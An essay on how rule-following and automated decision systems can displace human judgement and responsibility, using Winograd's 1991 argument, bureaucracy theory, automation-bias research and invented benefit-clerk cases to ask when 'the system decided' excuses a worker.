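# Rule-following and responsibility: how "that's what the system says" displaces judgement in human and automated decisions

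## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Offices that handle many similar cases, such as claims or loan applications, decide most of them by rules set in advance. Staff apply the rules, often with software that stores them or works out the answer. When a decision turns out badly, staff may say that the rule or the computer made it. Scholars of computing, administration, psychology and law disagree about whether this way of working weakens people's responsibility for results, and about what "responsibility" means here. In a 1991 essay, the computer scientist Terry Winograd briefly argued that it does weaken responsibility.

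An invented example shows the situation he had in mind. A man applies for a disability benefit. The scheme refuses anyone who misses the medical assessment without giving notice, and he missed his because he was unconscious in hospital with the illness he is claiming for. The clerk has the hospital's letter and can see that refusing him is absurd, but she refuses him anyway and tells him that the system allows nothing else.

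Suppose the system is a manual. The clerk finds the paragraph on missed assessments, decides that it fits, and writes "refused" on the form. She could still write "approved", though her supervisor might reverse the decision and reprimand her. Now suppose the system is a program. She ticks a box for non-attendance, the screen shows a refusal, and the button for approving the claim is greyed out. She says the same words to the man in both cases. British viewers would recognise them from the sketch show *Little Britain*, in which a bank worker typed in each customer's request and answered "computer says no".

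Real agencies mix the manual and the program. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the US Social Security Administration as a combination of rules, the officials who act within them, and technologies, from punch cards to computers, that extend the officials' memory. But the two versions of the story differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The clerk using the manual judges for herself whether "missed without notice" fits an unconscious man, whereas the program applies a decision that a developer made long before, for every claimant at once. The program also removes a choice that the manual left her, if only at some risk to herself, though software could show the same refusal and leave the approval button working.

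### Winograd's passage

Winograd's "Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?", published in Sheehan and Sosna's *The Boundaries of Humanity* (1991), discusses expert systems, the practical AI programs of the 1980s. An expert system holds simple facts and "if … then" rules that its builders write by hand, often after interviewing experts. One of Winograd's examples is the rule that if a sulfate ion test is positive, the spilled material is sulfuric acid. The program chains such rules together to reach a conclusion, and its builders cannot foresee every combination.

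Winograd compared these programs to bureaucracies in their strengths as well as their weaknesses. Both are predictable and work best where the world is stable and exceptions are few, and both go wrong when a rule's words are separated from their context. A doctor who asks a nurse "Is the patient eating?" may want to know whether she is at lunch right now, whether an anorexic patient has eaten enough in the past day, or whether a patient just out of surgery has taken any food by mouth. The nurse usually knows which the doctor means. But a rule has to fix one meaning for everybody, so in the clerk's program "did not attend" covers both the man who threw the letter away and the man in intensive care.

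Winograd wrote that when someone sees a job as the correct application of a set of rules, on paper or in a computer, "there is a loss of personal responsibility or commitment". A clerk says "I just follow the rules", and a person using a computer system says "That's what the knowledge base says." Both are committed to applying the procedure faithfully, but not to results that are appropriate when judged in a larger human context.

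Winograd's second argument does not depend on anyone's attitude. The person who writes a rule cannot be committed to its consequences in situations they cannot foresee, and the person who applies it cannot be committed to its wording or to the mechanics that produced the answer. He concluded: "The result belongs to no one." If this is right, it holds even in an office full of conscientious people, because it follows from how work and knowledge are divided among them. An experiment on attitudes might therefore neither support nor refute it. Winograd gave no data for either argument and reasoned from the similarity between expert systems and offices.

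He used "commitment" to mean "something more general than the kind of accountability that is argued in court". He took the idea from philosophers of language such as J. L. Austin and Jürgen Habermas, who treated speaking as a way of taking on obligations. A nurse who says "the patient is eating" offers to stand by the remark and to explain what she meant if asked. On this account, a clerk who says "I am refusing your claim" takes on an obligation to defend the refusal or reconsider it. A clerk who says "the system refused it" is using a system defence, a claim that the decision is not one's own because a rule or a computer produced it. This leaves the claimant with nobody to argue with.

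Winograd's argument was about expert systems, whose rules are written by hand. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that machine-learned systems reach their goals without an explicit set of instructions. Nobody writes the rule, so the people who chose the data and the objective take the place of the rule-writer in Winograd's argument. The worker who applies the output is no better placed than before, and possibly worse, since she cannot look the rule up. Winograd's complaint about rigidity is harder to apply to these systems. He allowed that a system that develops through experience might escape the blindness he found in hand-written rules, though he thought the learning systems of his day were unproven.

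### Discretion, overrides and automated advice

Discretion is the authority to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The clerk would have it if the manual added "unless there was good reason". Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, credit Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon with the standard argument for giving it to officials, which is that nobody can write instructions for every situation an official will meet. An override is a worker's decision to depart from the outcome a system gives or recommends. Discretion and overrides are separate, because a clerk with wide discretion may never override anything and a clerk with none may still do so secretly by changing the date of the assessment.

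The clerk's program makes the decision itself. If it had shown "refusal recommended" and left both buttons working, it would have been decision support, which is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Researchers look for automation bias in decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, takes its definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. People then make errors of omission, missing a problem because the system did not flag it, or errors of commission, following the system when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

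The clerk's problem is somewhat different, because she has read the hospital's letter and already knows that the refusal is wrong. Training her to be more suspicious of the computer would not help the man at her desk.

### Causing, deserving blame, being liable, feeling responsible

Porter and colleagues adapt a classification of responsibility by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causing an outcome is the easiest test to meet. An actor need only be one cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. The clerk meets this test in both versions of the story, because her entry on the form or the screen helped produce the refusal. The developer and whoever drafted the rule also meet it.

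To deserve blame, on their account, the clerk must also have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise. She must have known or been able to foresee what would follow, and she must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. She certainly knew what would follow. Whether she could have chosen otherwise is less clear, particularly with the grey button, and whether she is to blame depends largely on that.

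Legal liability has its own conditions. To win a claim in negligence, the common law's usual action for careless harm, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The law can also hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong, even if the employer was not at fault.

Felt responsibility is psychological and can differ from all of these. It is a person's own sense of having caused an outcome and being answerable for it. A driver may feel responsible for years after an accident that nobody could have avoided, and an official may feel nothing about a cruelty that she could easily have prevented. An experiment showing that people *feel* less responsible under some arrangement therefore cannot, on its own, show that they *are* less responsible.

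Porter and colleagues also discuss role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that attach to a position. Winograd objected to the rule-application view of a job, on which the work is good if the procedure was correct, whatever happened to the person affected. Role-responsibility lets us describe this attitude fairly exactly, as that of a clerk who does the tasks of a position but neglects its duties.

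### Five statements that evidence could contradict

Responsibility and commitment may change independently, though Winograd's phrase "responsibility or commitment" suggests that they change together. The statements below therefore separate what a worker feels, does and cares about. The last two statements go beyond what he wrote, since he did not say that software has the stronger effect or discuss how onlookers respond to the defence.

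1. Felt responsibility falls. People who take the rule-application view should feel less answerable for a bad outcome than people who think their job is to get the outcome right. Equal feelings in both groups, about the same outcome, would count against the statement. The comparison has to hold real power constant, though. Schmitz and Bryson describe the "public service bargain", Hood and Lodge's name for a deal in which officials accept less discretion and in exchange carry diffused responsibility. An official under that deal who feels less responsible may simply have an accurate view of her position. Questionnaires add a further difficulty, because anyone who expects blame has a motive to report feeling uninvolved.

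2. Checking falls. Researchers can measure this without asking about feelings. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with correct computer support, with incorrect support and with none. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give alerts, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in the condition without software. Had they caught just as many, that would have counted against the statement. These figures count errors, so they reveal the amount of checking only indirectly, and they say nothing about who felt responsible. Writers on the subject sometimes blur this. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, "perhaps transferring responsibility for decision-making onto the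 machine". Perhaps. A clinician may also stop looking because the system has been right for months, and still regard every diagnosis as her own.

3. Concern for the result falls. This is the nearest to Winograd's own meaning and the hardest to measure. Commitment to results means caring whether the outcome is right in its full human context, and acting on the care. Checking is a poor substitute, since the clerk in the example checked perfectly well. A better measure is what workers do, at some cost to themselves, once they have seen that a result is wrong. If rule-bound clerks regularly ring supervisors, help claimants to appeal or spend a lunch hour finding the one form that the program will accept, they have kept their commitment, even if they also say "the system won't let me". Such behaviour, as common among workers who take the rule-application view as among others, would count against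 the statement. A simple comparison between offices would not settle it, because people who care less about results may choose rule-bound jobs in the first place.

4. Software has a stronger effect than rules that a person looks up and applies. A fair test needs the same rule and the same freedom to depart from it, once on paper and once on a screen. Comparing a flexible manual with a locked program would mostly measure the loss of discretion. The statement fails if the difference disappears once discretion is equal, or if software sometimes makes people more answerable. Winograd's essay contains an example of the latter. Robert Howard had studied professionals who evaluated loan applications for the World Bank and used computers on field missions, and he argued that the computers made their reasoning more visible to clients, who could then dispute the assumptions behind the numbers. Schmitz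 and Bryson reject the idea that AI must create "ethics sinks", their term for arrangements in which responsibility dissipates, and trace them to decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. They argue for this from theory and do not measure it, but it does imply something testable: the design of a system should matter more than the fact that it is software.

5. The defence reduces the blame that others assign. The obvious experiment gives people the same bad decision with and without "the system decided", and asks how much they blame the worker. Equal blame, or more of it, would count against the statement. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) comes close, using bail decisions made with AI assistance. Its participants attributed the task, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but they attributed causation, blame and liability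 to humans and AI to a similar degree. People are evidently willing to blame a machine. It does not follow that they blame the human less on that account, because blame need not come in a fixed amount to share out. Participants also assigned little liability to either, and the study suggests that they may have thought compensation was a matter for the court or the government. An experiment that offers only the clerk and the computer as candidates could therefore miss where the blame goes.

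## Theories of why applying rules weakens commitment to results

Sociologists and psychologists had described people like Winograd's clerk long before he did, and they explained their behaviour in different ways. Some thought that rule-bound work changes what a person cares about. Others thought that the clerk may care as much as ever, but that the organisation leaves nobody able to answer for the result. These explanations call for different remedies, since retraining the clerk achieves little if nobody she can phone has the power to change the rule.

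### Weber's official and Merton's

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote the classic account of why organisations run on rules, published after his death in *Economy and Society*. Sager and Rosser's *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) describes Weber's account as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model of an organisation whose staff are professional, disciplined, impersonal and rule-bound.

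In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber compared bureaucracy to machine production and older forms of administration to handwork. He considered bureaucracy faster, more precise, more predictable and often cheaper. Under the older forms, local notables did public business as a sideline, and lords granted favours to people they liked. Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation out of their work. This can protect a claimant whom the clerk dislikes. Weber granted in a parenthesis that bureaucracy also makes it harder to handle each case as its circumstances require, but he did not pursue the point.

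Weber's official still has commitments, because anyone who takes office accepts a duty of loyalty to its *purpose*. In his lecture *Politics as Vocation*, Weber added that an official's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously, as if he agreed with it, even when he has objected that it is wrong and his superior insists. Weber assigned personal responsibility to the political leader, who cannot pass it on.

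On this view, "I just follow the rules" can be an honest report of where responsibility lies, and du Gay still defends the ethos behind it in *The Bureaucratic Vocation*. But Weber expects officials to raise their objections before complying, so a clerk who files the hospital's letter and tells nobody has not done what he asked. The arrangement also needs a leader who actually answers for the rule.

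In a 1940 essay, later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that officials tend to lose sight of their office's aims. An office needs staff who behave reliably, so it teaches them more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge's supports stronger than the expected load requires. The devotion then shifts from the office's aims to the details of procedure, which Merton called displacement of goals. Staff come to treat rules as binding in themselves and cannot adapt to cases the drafters never envisaged. Merton thought that staff seldom notice this displacement fully, because the rules have acquired a meaning for them beyond their use.

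His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, and the labour department ruled that the expedition had broken his residence. He had travelled on an American-flagged ship, as a member of an American expedition, to a base on land that the United States had some claim to. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not treat the base as American soil without intruding on international questions outside its authority.

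This example is weaker than Merton thought. The bureau's reason was fairly good, because a naturalization office that settled claims to Antarctica would be making foreign policy. The officials may well have thought the outcome absurd, so the case shows that a rule produced a bad result, but not that anyone had stopped caring about results.

If displacement happens, it should produce distinctive signs, whether or not a computer is involved. The clerk would sincerely believe that the refusal was correct and feel no unease about it. Her attachment to the rules should grow with her years of service and be strongest where the office rewards conformity.

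### Winograd's writer and applier

Merton's explanation depends on what officials come to value, whereas Winograd's argument that no one is responsible for the result depends only on what each person knows and when they know it.

People write rules in advance and can't foresee every situation. In his essay, reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), Winograd imagined someone writing rules for acid spills who does not think of rain coming through the roof, a power cut, or a bottle with the wrong label. Adding rules covers more situations but still leaves gaps. After fifteen years of development, CADUCEUS, a medical diagnosis program, had 6,500 rules about symptoms, but by one report it was right in only 75% of carefully selected test cases.

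Rules also combine in ways that nobody planned. When they produce a wrong answer, there may be no faulty rule to find, because each works well in other cases. So even an engineer who is willing to accept blame for her rules may be unable to say which of them caused the error, or what to change.

The person who applies the rules did not word them or see how the program reached its answer, so they can vouch for little beyond having typed the facts correctly. Winograd added that such a system still has a human element. Human error moves to a place where it is harder to see. Instead of failing because an operator fell asleep, a power plant fails because an engineer forgot to write a rule for a fault that occurs during a test of the emergency system while the backup is out of order.

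Winograd's argument is weakest where it infers that the drafter cannot be committed to what happens in a case because she could not foresee it. People often commit themselves to things they cannot foresee, as an insurer does when it promises to pay for fire damage without knowing which houses will burn down. The drafter of the missed-assessment rule could likewise promise to review any refusal that a clerk sends back, and the clerk could answer for her own decision to apply the rule to this man, even though she did not write it. The argument therefore explains how a result can end up with no owner when nobody makes such promises, but it does not show that this must happen. It also suggests that results should have owners more often in offices where caseworkers help to draft the rules, or where drafters deal with the complaints, than in offices that keep the two jobs apart.

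### Guilt and involvement

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people ordinarily refrain from doing harm because they expect to reproach themselves afterwards. Self-reproach depends on seeing oneself as the cause of the harm, so people can do harm without feeling bad about it if they play down their own part, which they do in several ways. They may displace responsibility by telling themselves that an authority is responsible for what they do, as many of Stanley Milgram's obedient subjects did, or diffuse it by pointing to all the other people who each did a small part.

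Bandura distinguished a person's duty to her superiors from her responsibility for the effects of her actions. An official can take the duty very seriously while denying responsibility for the effects. Winograd similarly describes a clerk who is committed only to following procedure faithfully.

But for Bandura, disowning the decision removes guilt that the clerk would otherwise feel, so she should do it mainly when she can see that she is doing harm. She would say "the system refused it" to the man from intensive care and take personal credit for approving the next claim. Merton's official has no guilt to escape, because he thinks the refusal was right, so he should cite the rules as readily for good news as for bad. Bandura's account also requires an authority, so it fits a program only if the clerk takes the output as an instruction, or thinks the managers who installed the program are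 giving one.

*Mind Over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes five stages in acquiring a skill, from novice to expert. A novice applies rules that ignore context, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. If she follows them correctly and things still go badly, she blames the rules. At the middle stage, competence, there are too many features to attend to and no rule for choosing among them, so the learner has to pick a plan. Because she picked it, she feels responsible for how it turns out. Experts mostly act without consulting rules and are thoroughly involved in the outcome.

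If making choices is what makes people feel involved, software that prevents a clerk from choosing leaves them as uninvolved as a novice, even after twenty years' experience. Where staff have some discretion, involvement should rise with experience. Merton would expect devotion to procedure to rise instead. Researchers could test this against personnel records, but the results would be hard to interpret if the staff who cared most about claimants had resigned.

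The skill model may not fit office work. The Dreyfuses drew on activities such as chess, driving and flying, in which learners soon find out how they did. A clerk who refuses a claim may never hear what became of the claimant, and without that feedback she seems unlikely to develop an expert's feeling for good outcomes.

### Nobody to answer

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not make decisions that call for compassion or wisdom. He also worried about programs that nobody understands. Teams build and patch a large program over many years, and then the original programmers leave. By then the organisation depends on the program and keeps using it. Its managers still believe they are making the decisions, although none of them could explain the program's answers.

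One review of the book, copied to a blog by akito-fujita (2023), accepted that managers had abdicated some responsibility to technology, but attributed the problem more to the managers than to the machines. Competent managers, according to the reviewer, understand the basis of a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them. A program that can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions is less dangerous, whoever uses it. There is still disagreement about whether explanations would be enough. If the problem is opacity, a good explanation of each output should restore the clerk's sense that the decision is hers. But if refusing a sick man calls for compassion, she could understand the program perfectly and the decision would still lack compassion.

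The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked in 1996 what prevents anyone from being answerable when computers do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* groups her with writers who object to treating responsibility as purely a matter of who has to pay compensation. She identified four barriers:

- Many hands: so many people contributed to the outcome that it is hard to attribute it to any of them.
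- Bugs: developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software, so that nobody need apologise for a particular one.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as though it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software while declining to answer for the harm it does.

Scapegoating is the only one of these barriers to accountability that the clerk creates herself. If she accepted her full share of the blame, the others would remain. The excuse about bugs does not apply in her case, because the program did exactly what its developers intended. Anyone who wants to hold the rule's drafters accountable has to work out who was responsible among the many people involved and, if a contractor supplied the program, contend with the terms of the contract.

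Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, coined the phrase "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement in which people affected by a decision cannot reach anyone with the power to change it. A rule book, a computer system or a set of best practices can work this way. Claimants deal with a clerk who cannot change the rule, while the official who could change it never meets them. That official therefore doesn't learn how the rule affects people, and the office keeps making the same mistake. Davies adds that this can be convenient for managers, who avoid blame for decisions they control.

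On Davies's account, compensation alone would not solve the problem. An agency could pay the man in full and keep the rule, so that somebody was liable but the accountability sink remained. The sign of a sink is that the same error keeps happening, and the cure would be a way for problems at the desk to reach someone with authority over the rule. If errors fell after an agency introduced this, with the same clerks holding the same attitudes, that would support Davies's explanation over Merton's.

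### When nobody wrote the rule

All of these writers assumed that somebody wrote the rules, even if that person had since left. A machine-learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead. A 1988 essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, carried in the same journal issue that reprinted Winograd's, explains how this affects the idea of an author. Each unit inside a simple neural network can be described as detecting some feature of the input, but the feature will usually have no name in any human vocabulary, and one more training example may change it. When such a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may say that it failed to generalise. The Dreyfuses pointed out that one could equally say it had been using a different definition from the designer's all along.

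So Winograd's point about authors is stronger in one respect when applied to learned models. The writer of the missed-assessment rule could not foresee the man in hospital, but she could at least read her rule and see that it covered him. The developers of a learned model may be unable to do even that. They limit the range of patterns that the network can learn, and they can test it on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it. That allows them to vouch for an error rate, but not for the answer in one man's case.

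*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) examines Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability in data-driven systems and finds that all of them persist. These systems seem to strengthen the excuse about bugs the most. A programmer can usually find and fix a bug, but a developer who expects a model to be wrong in 3% of cases can describe any particular victim as part of that 3%.

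Winograd's complaint about gaps applies less evenly to newer systems. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) observes that a computer can process only the kinds of data it was built to receive, and that learned systems often take over the biases of the people whose past decisions they learned from. A scoring model with no field for hospital letters cannot take the letter into account, just as the old program could not. A language model accepts ordinary text, so it can read the letter if someone supplies it. It would also usually handle Winograd's question about whether the patient is eating.

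His point about the worker does not depend on any of this, because it concerns how she sees her job. If an agency replaces the manual with a learned model, the clerk can no longer apply rules about assessments, but she can apply one much shorter rule, which is to accept the output. Managers might write this rule down. Perhaps more often, they would encourage it indirectly, by requiring a written justification only when a clerk disagrees with the model. The short rule does have an author, and it leaves the clerk even less to decide than the manual did, since she at least had to judge whether a paragraph fitted the case. One could find out whether workers have adopted the rule by asking them what would count as a mistake in their job. A clerk who mentions typing errors and late files, but never a wrong refusal, has the rule-application view.

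Language models complicate this because, unlike a manual, they can give reasons on request. A clerk who gets an explanation may be better placed to judge an output and to make the decision her own. But on Winograd's account, giving a reason means undertaking to stand by it, and the model loses nothing if the reason is bad. Similarly, the essay *Joseph Weizenbaum* quotes Weizenbaum asking what it could mean to speak of risk or courage in connection with machines. The conversational form may also make scapegoating easier, since people probably find it more natural to blame a persona than a table of rules. *The Limits of Computation*, which rereads Weizenbaum's book in light of ChatGPT, suggests that OpenAI probably chose the chatbot format because the underlying model could create personas.

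### Other reasons for doing what the system says

A worker can follow a system into a bad result because she is too busy to do anything else, even if her view of the job hasn't changed. *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom* (Bratus and Shubina, 2015) describes how she has to work out where the program will depart from what she would do, and then find a way to do what it won't. In a hurried office she may not notice the difference. The paper retells a patient's account of nearly dying in a hospital where staff asked him for his history 11 times and entered the answers in an electronic record that nobody seemed to read. One intensive-care nurse spent over an hour correcting the record and telephoned the pharmacy repeatedly to get him his drugs. Her actions could be explained by her caring more than her colleagues did or by her having fewer patients that day.

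Fear is another possible explanation. Merton observed that pensions, fixed pay rises and promotion by seniority give officials good reason to conform, and that this makes them timid. He treated timidity as part of the same process as displacement, but a timid clerk may know that a refusal is wrong and issue it anyway to protect her pension.

Or the worker may trust the system because it deserves trust. Checking an output is worthwhile, roughly, when

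(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is right, d is the chance that a check would reveal an error, L is the harm that correcting the error would prevent and c is the cost of the check. Take a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases, and a ten-minute check that catches half of its errors. Staff would have to check 400 cases to catch one error, which is about 67 hours of work. That is absurd for a parking permit and possibly quite reasonable for a disability benefit. A worker who skips the check on parking permits has not stopped caring about results. She has counted the other results that she could achieve in 67 hours.

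This defence does not help a clerk who is holding the hospital's letter. For her, p is the tool's accuracy for people who missed an assessment because they were unconscious, which is close to zero, rather than its average accuracy. Reasonable trust should end when the worker has information that the system lacks, or after the system fails. Bratus and Shubina report a case in which an automated drug dispenser stopped responding while a critically ill patient waited in an emergency department. The staff found the drugs elsewhere, and the nurses afterwards began hoarding drugs because they no longer trusted the dispenser. Hoarding undermined the hospital's control of its stock, and people who care only about procedure would not do it.

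The explanations differ in what should change the worker's behaviour and in what she would say privately about the refusal.

| Why she follows the system | What should change her behaviour | Her private opinion of the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She thinks that correct procedure is the job | A different idea of the job; extra time or protection should do little | It was correct |
| She is too busy | A lighter caseload | She has not formed one |
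| She fears discipline | A believable promise that overriding carries no penalty | It was wrong |
| She trusts the tool for good reason | Evidence that it fails in cases like this one | Probably right, until she sees the evidence |
| She has no power to override | A working "approve" button | It was wrong |

A researcher could learn workers' private opinions by asking them, anonymously, what an official with unlimited authority should do with the same file. This avoids asking them how responsible they feel. Bandura's clerk is harder to identify this way because she, like the frightened clerk, would say that the refusal was wrong. She would differ mainly in being less troubled by it.

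One of these causes can also lead to another. Bratus and Shubina argue that rules people cannot bend teach them helplessness, so a clerk might begin with no power to override the system and end up with no interest in doing so. Researchers who surveyed clerks only once would find both conditions but could not tell which came first. They would learn more by giving clerks the power to override and watching whether they use it. A clerk who starts approving claims right away had lacked only the power. If she does not use it for months, despite having time and no penalty to fear, her view of the job has probably changed, unless she has forgotten how to judge a claim, which training could fix.

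## When following the system excuses the person who followed it

A clerk may have stopped caring about results and still have a good excuse for one particular refusal. Another may care a great deal and have no excuse at all. So finding out why people follow a system does not settle whether they are to blame for following it. For that, the system defence has to stand up as a moral argument. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

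- The system produced the decision.
- What the system produces is not my doing.
- I answer only for what I do.
- So I do not have to answer for the decision.

The argument is weak where it claims that what the system produces is not the clerk's doing. She typed in the missed assessment and sent the letter, so she helped to cause the refusal. She needs a better premise to keep the conclusion, and "that's what the system says" can be read as either an excuse or a justification. If it is an excuse, she admits that the refusal was wrong but says that she could not have known or could not have helped it. She might instead mean it as a justification, that refusing was the right thing for someone in her job to do even though the man ought to have had the money.

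### What an excuse needs

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the usual test in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). People are responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In an office, it helps to divide compulsion into three parts, which together with ignorance make four conditions that bear on the excuse.

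Whether following the system excuses a clerk depends on four conditions. The first is what she knew or should have found out. The second is whether she had the power to change the outcome by any means, regular or irregular, and the third is whether she had the authority to change it. She can have one without the other. A clerk may be able to change the outcome by secretly altering the date of an assessment, though she has no authority to do so. Another may have a manual that allows waivers but no box for them on her screen. The fourth condition is what she would have lost by refusing to go along, compared with what the claimant stood to lose. Fear of a reprimand is a fair excuse for letting a wrong parking fine through, but a poor one for leaving a sick man without an income.

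Some of these conditions excuse more than others. If the clerk could not change the outcome, she is not to blame for failing to change it. If she could have changed it but lacked the authority, she would have had to break a rule, and breaking it might have been right. Each of her acts that day also needs its own excuse. Even if she could not approve the claim, she could perhaps have told the man how to appeal.

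### Arendt on cogs

People who offer the defence often add that somebody else would have done the same. Hannah Arendt argued against this in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that The Montréal Review republished in 2023. She had reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and had expected his lawyers to call him a small cog.

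Arendt thought it accurate, as political science, to describe an official as a cog in a system. Any administration has to be able to replace each of its staff without changing how it works, so it is often true that someone else would have done the job. But that is a fact about the administration, and a court tries a person. If the defendant says that the system did it and he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one or remained one. He can pass the blame to other people, who may then become defendants themselves, but not to "bureaucratic necessity".

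If the clerk refuses to send the letter and a colleague sends it ten minutes later, the man is no better off, so in one sense she had no power to change the outcome. But she could still choose not to be the person who sent it. Arendt thought that this choice mattered enormously in Nazi Germany. The people she admired there refused to take part even when refusing would change nothing, because they did not want to live with themselves as murderers. She observed that these people did not apply rules automatically, whereas many of those with the firmest moral rules had exchanged one set for another almost overnight.

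Arendt argued that adults who "obey" a state whose laws command murder are really supporting it, and should be asked why. It would be odd to hold a benefits clerk to the same standard. The clerk's work supports a scheme that pays most of its claimants what they are owed. If every clerk resigned over the man from intensive care, the next claimant in his position would deal with clerks who cared less.

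Arendt did leave room for excuses. She treated the system as a mitigating circumstance, much as a court might treat poverty, and she accepted complete powerlessness as a valid excuse, though she thought recognising one's own powerlessness took some honesty. She also called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody". First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her later book *On Violence*, where she wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves nobody with whom one can argue or to whom one can present grievances. Davies's accountability sink is a similar idea. Arendt's phrase is compatible with her refusal to let officials blame the system, because "nobody" describes what the claimant finds when he looks for someone to complain to, rather than what each official did.

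### Four clerks

Four invented clerks each send a wrong refusal. Nadia's program has no override. Olive's has one, but she has never used it in six years. Sam suspects the program has an error but says nothing. Tess raises an objection with her supervisor, loses the argument and sends the letter.

| Clerk | What the clerk knows | Power to change the outcome | Authority to change it | Cost of acting |
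| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia | She has the hospital's letter | None | None | A few minutes to help with an appeal |
| Olive | She has the hospital's letter | Yes | Yes | A written explanation |
| Sam | He has noticed a pattern and not asked about it | Possibly, by reporting it | To report it, but not to fix it | An awkward email |
| Tess | She has the hospital's letter and has told her supervisor | Only by defying an instruction | None | Discipline, perhaps dismissal |

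Nadia has a full excuse for the refusal, but not for how she handles the rest of the conversation. If she tells the man that he can appeal, and puts the letter where the appeal officer will see it, she has done about all anyone could ask. If she says "computer says no" and calls the next number, she is to blame for that. Australian aged-care assessors have worked in a position close to hers.

Olive has the knowledge, the power and the authority, so whether she is excused depends on how much of a burden overriding the program would be. If it means five minutes of typing, she has no excuse. If her managers count overrides against her at appraisal, she has a partial excuse, because her power to override is then more formal than real. The excuse is only partial because a worse appraisal matters much less than the loss of a disability benefit. The program's good record does not excuse her, because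 she has the hospital's letter.

Whether Sam is excused depends on what he knows. Suppose five claimants in a month have told him their letters arrived after the appointment. He doesn't know that the program is sending letters late. He could find out, or ask somebody else to, but he would rather not.

David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman discussed people in Sam's position in "Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy" (Michigan Law Review, 1992). An employee of a large organisation may not know what her superiors are planning, how her subordinates carry out her instructions or what happens to the people affected. If ignorance excused her in the ordinary way, it would excuse almost everyone. They argued that employees therefore have a duty to try to find out what is going on and to report possible problems to their superiors.

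Some people deliberately avoid learning facts that could make them responsible. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, described how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask a client whether he did it. They ask what evidence he thinks the police have, and interrupt him if he seems about to confess. The legal scholar William Simon, in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, found deliberate ignorance in scandals from Watergate to Enron, where people limited their responsibility by avoiding both knowledge and clear statements. People still disagree about whether deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, raise the question of whether it should be treated like ordinary ignorance at all.

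*Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that some lawyers and doctors are justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is telling the truth, and that choosing ignorance deserves blame only when the choice was unjustified. A clerk who avoids learning which claimants go to her church has a good reason for staying ignorant. Sam has a weaker one, since he wants to avoid an awkward email.

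Sam's duty has limits, because a clerk who investigated every doubt would decide very few claims and keep other claimants waiting longer. But Sam only has to pass the five suspicious cases to someone who can look at the program. That takes a quarter of an hour, and a fault that sends letters late will probably affect hundreds of people.

Tess has done what Weber asked of an official by objecting and then carrying out the instruction conscientiously. Her supervisor now has the knowledge as well as the power and authority, and can't offer any of a clerk's excuses. That doesn't automatically reduce Tess's share of the blame, but she has a good answer about this letter, particularly if the man can appeal and she tells him so.

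This answer may not excuse Tess indefinitely. Arendt wrote about officials who claimed to have stayed in their jobs to prevent something worse, and remarked that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". If Tess objects to the same rule every week, loses every week and sends two hundred letters, her objections start to look like part of the office routine. At some point she owes the claimants a step that is harder for her to take, such as a complaint to an ombudsman. There is no formula for when, but it should come sooner where the harm is severe and the appeals do not work.

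### Aaronson's test

All four clerks might use the same words at the desk, but in *On blankfaces* the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts great weight on how such words are used. "Blankface" is his family's private term for anyone who enjoys making others miserable by behaving like a cog in a broken machine and who meets every argument by repeating the rule. He has no sympathy for such people and thinks they chose to stop seeing what was in front of them. If a superior or an inflexible computer system forced him to do something absurd to someone, he says, he would at least be sheepish about it.

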